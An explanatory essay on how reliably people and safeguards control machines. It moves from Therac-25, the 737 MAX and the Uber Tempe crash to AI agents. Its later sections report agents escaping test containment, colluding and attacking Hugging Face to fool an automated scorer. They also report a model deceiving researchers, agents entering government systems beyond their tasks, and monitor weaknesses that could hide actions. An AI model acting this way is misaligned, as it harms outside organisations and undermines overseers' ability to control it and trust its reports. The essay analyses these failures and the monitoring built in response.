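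Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine massively overdosed six people, some of whom died. After the second accident, the manufacturer, AECL, could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch. It changed the switch mechanism and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed, including one in Texas after an operator corrected a typing mistake faster than the software could handle. The screen indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, so the operator pressed the key to continue.

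The earlier model's software contained the same kind of error, but the error only blew fuses, because separate hardware stopped the beam. Few accidents allow a comparison this close to a controlled one. It suggests that relying on software alone did more harm than the programming error did by itself.

AECL eventually reversed that decision. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, describes a later analysis in which an outside consultant searched the program for coding errors. The final report called for 10 hardware changes, and the most significant were interlocks to back up the software.

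Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that the record has gaps because no official body investigated the accidents. The beliefs of AECL's engineers have to be inferred from documents like the fault tree. About 30 years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that many hardware engineers still had great confidence in software, and that software often controlled the hardware backups that remained. This is an experienced specialist's impression, not a survey result.

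### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, using skills and procedures they already had.

This assumption affected the hazard rating. Engineers rate each failure in an airliner by the severity of its effects, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be. Under US guidance, a "major" failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "catastrophic" one only about once in a billion. Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as major because it counted on the pilots to limit the effects. If Boeing had assumed that the pilots might not respond in time and had rated the failure as catastrophic, the requirement would have been 10,000 times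 stricter.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed at Ejere on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board the two planes died. In both cases a sensor had given false readings and MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both investigations, found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions behind the hazard rating.

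The sensor fault had set off several alerts at once. According to Aerospace America, these can increase pilots' workload, and the combination did not prompt the crews to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all the alerts together. The NTSB also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration, whose guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots' responses without clearly explaining how to allow for multiple alerts. The NTSB's chairman, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said Boeing and the regulator had both assumed the crews would react differently.

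Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to unintended MCAS activation within four seconds, but some evidence against this assumption existed before the crashes. The *Final Committee Report* by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority says that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

The assumption that pilots could correct the fault was partly right. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that was moving the nose down, and landed safely. A third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit helped them. But pilots could not correct the fault nearly as reliably as the rating required.

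Boeing overestimated how easy the machine was to control because it expected too much of the people who would control it. This error differs from the usual belief that people are the unreliable part of a system.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by an experimental automated system struck and killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber knew the system was unfinished, so it put an operator in the driver's seat and assumed she would watch the road and take over when necessary. Until a few months earlier, it had used two operators in each car.

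Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. The NTSB told the Senate Commerce Committee that this removed a layer of protection, because Uber had not fully replaced what those systems could do. The car's safety therefore depended more on the operator.

The NTSB, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), criticised Uber's risk assessment as well as the operator. Uber did not adequately recognise the risk of automation complacency or develop effective measures against it, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. The company seems to have counted the operator as a safeguard without estimating how often she would fail.

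*“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash*, from the European Transport Safety Council, repeats the finding that the automated system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system did not correctly classify her or predict her path. The operator had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph and was about 35 centimetres from the pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Under the timing condition, there was probably enough time to act, but the operator noticed too late.

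The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. The human factors specialist Marc Green objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*, arguing that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after the car had completed the test route 72 times without trouble. "Inevitable" is probably too strong, since an operator can decide not to use a phone. But Green is right that a company should not base its safety case on a kind of attention people are known to sustain badly. Anyone who recorded only one critical reason for this crash, as in the 94% statistic, would probably choose the operator and leave out the software's failure to recognise the pedestrian.

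Developers usually train object-recognition software on examples, so the Tempe car was closer to automation that learns than the Therac-25 or MCAS were. The findings about the operator would also apply to a car that followed fixed rules.

### How people supervise AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools such as a computer's command line to carry out a task over many steps. Companies that provide agents can count how often users approve, reject or interrupt their actions. Anthropic has published several such figures for Claude Code, an agent that writes software. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve its actions.

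An Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users turned off manual approval completely in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A blog's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%.

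Experienced users therefore seem to stop checking every action and instead step in when something looks wrong. This may be a sensible way to use limited attention. But the interruption rate does not show what share of the agent's mistakes people catch. Experienced users also set more ambitious tasks, so the agent may make more mistakes.

Anthropic attributes the change to gradually growing trust, but adds that some users may always have wanted a more independent agent and changed the settings once they knew the product. Users may also turn off approval because their files are easy to restore, or because they are tired of clicking. The figures measure how much users rely on the agent, not whether they think it is easy to control.

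*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

Users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action, but this doesn't prove they were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic has better evidence that people look less closely at permission requests than at plans. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of single actions. People may find a plan easier to judge, and they see far fewer plans than permission requests.

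### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in isolated environments that were supposed to have no internet access. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it had tested and validated this containment.

OpenAI left out some of the safeguards it uses for released products because it wanted to find out what these models could do. It also did not run the automated monitoring that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, which it already used in much of its other work. OpenAI has not published a risk assessment for the tests, so it is partly an inference that its belief in containment influenced these decisions. But it would have had little reason to accept such weak safeguards if it had expected the agents to get out.

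The agents escaped, communicated with one another without permission, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ajeya Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate worked together, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Cotra works for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and was one of three outside researchers who investigated the incident.

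OpenAI took days to find out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it connected its agents to the attack. It was then able to stop the tests and quarantine the model. These are among the powers that make AI seem easier to control than people, but they didn't help OpenAI until it knew its agents were involved.

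Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. One of its teams had noticed related behaviour in late May, but the leaders who responded to a security problem in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. It also says it used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitoring methods for the investigation, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitoring would have detected something new.

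Some agents refused, on ethical grounds, to take part in the attack. Those that carried on seem to have been unusually persistent. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Cotra found that most of the agents attacking Hugging Face were looking for information about the automated scorer so that they could fool it. She had assumed that the agents were trying to steal answers, but they already had a way to get them.

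Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Samuel might have said the same. OpenAI calls the agents' actions dangerous and says that no human directed them. The two accounts are compatible, because people chose the goal but not the means. The dispute is partly the old one over whether a machine is still under control when it pursues its maker's goal by methods nobody foresaw.

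Cotra and her colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. They had to rely on AI agents to read them, including one that had taken part in the attack. They do not believe this agent deceived them but cannot confirm it, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded unauthorised real-world actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) of its cybersecurity tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, which relays a Live Science article. The institute said the setup of some tasks made them very hard or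 impossible.

UA.News also reports that in June an OpenAI agent with an ordinary research task, studying Australian health spending, gained access to a government statistics service, and then to three more government systems when it met obstacles. The service held aggregated statistics, not individual claims. OpenAI did not report the incident to the Australian authorities for almost three months.

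### How OpenAI changed its assessment

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that a loss of control was possible with current models. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also began requiring automated monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools in training or tests. If the monitoring raises a very serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent can do a lot in 30 minutes, and OpenAI says it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

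In September, another research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. By then OpenAI was reviewing its models' past activity more broadly, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

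OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had not followed instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it fell short of the company's requirements for staying within a task, getting authorisation and communicating with the user. These requirements largely concern controllability. Errors are also harder to notice when a model misreports its work.

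By November, OpenAI's stated position on containment had changed considerably. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on isolated environments alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour before a model moves to the next stage.

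A company under public scrutiny has reasons to sound cautious, so these statements are weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff believe. The pauses are better evidence because they set back OpenAI's own work. The company says its response caused significant delays, and eWeek puts the extra computing needed for monitoring during development at about 20%. But OpenAI was also responding to the growing abilities of its models, so its decisions reflect a higher estimate of the harm an agent could do as well as less confidence in controlling it.

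People who accept the same facts still draw different conclusions from them. A reader of Cotra's essay thought that OpenAI's precautions had simply been poor and asked why it had not run the tests on isolated machines. OpenAI's own tests partly support this criticism. The company found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same evaluation.

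Cotra told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, a personal judgement about a distance nobody can measure. Later findings give some support to her narrower claim about security. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research, the other organisation involved in the July investigation, had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

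### What the accident record leaves out

Accidents are a biased sample of attempts at control because they include only the failures. Suppose one supervisor faces 10,000 faults and corrects 99% of them, while another faces 200 and corrects half. Each will have 100 accidents. Someone who read only the accident reports could not tell that the first supervisor was much more reliable.

The safe Lion Air flight became widely known only because the same aircraft crashed the next day. The UK institute's figure of 10 in 122 runs is more informative than most because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. However, the agents in those tests were supposed to attack something, so the figure would be a poor estimate of how often an agent exceeds its instructions in an office.

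Hindsight can also make a reasonable assumption look careless. In May, OpenAI's team saw a few strange events among a vast number of ordinary ones, and the company had tested its containment. Boeing and Uber are easier to fault, because Boeing had seen a test pilot respond too slowly and Uber had chosen to switch off two working safety systems. AECL had some grounds for trusting software that had caused no known injuries in earlier machines, but none for giving a probability of one in 100 billion.

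The investigations also vary in quality. The NTSB is independent of the companies it investigates and spent more than a year on the Tempe crash. The outside researchers at OpenAI focused on one week of activity. METR has since called for independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the developer's remedies address the causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

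### Where automation was the better safeguard

Other evidence favours automation over people when the job is narrow. In Tempe, the braking system that Uber had switched off was not prone to boredom and would probably have done better than the operator. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with the system active, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, according to the NTSB's full report.

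Anthropic compared human review of its programming agent's actions with an automated check. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

| | Blocked by the tester | Approved by the tester | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
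| Blocked by the automated check | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Allowed by the automated check | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

(Anthropic gives the totals for each safeguard and the figures of 800 and 6. The others follow by subtraction.)

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. The testers also got worse during a session, which is consistent with laboratory research on monitoring. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

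The table also shows that a person would have added little to the automated check. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them, so using both safeguards would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands instead of 89.0%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own projects, who might have read the requests more carefully. Anthropic also sells the agent and published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still lets 11% of dangerous commands through. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads.

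Anthropic found a similar pattern in actual use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose between the two, so the groups may have been doing different work, and another AI model graded the harm.

These results show that people can be worse than software at supervising a machine, but not that the supervised machine was easy to control, since the automated check was stopping another program's misconduct. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. The check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

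Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment gives little reason to expect that a person who has already approved 50 routine requests will notice a dangerous one. The much higher rejection rate for plans suggests that someone who reviews only a few important changes may do better, but Anthropic did not test this.
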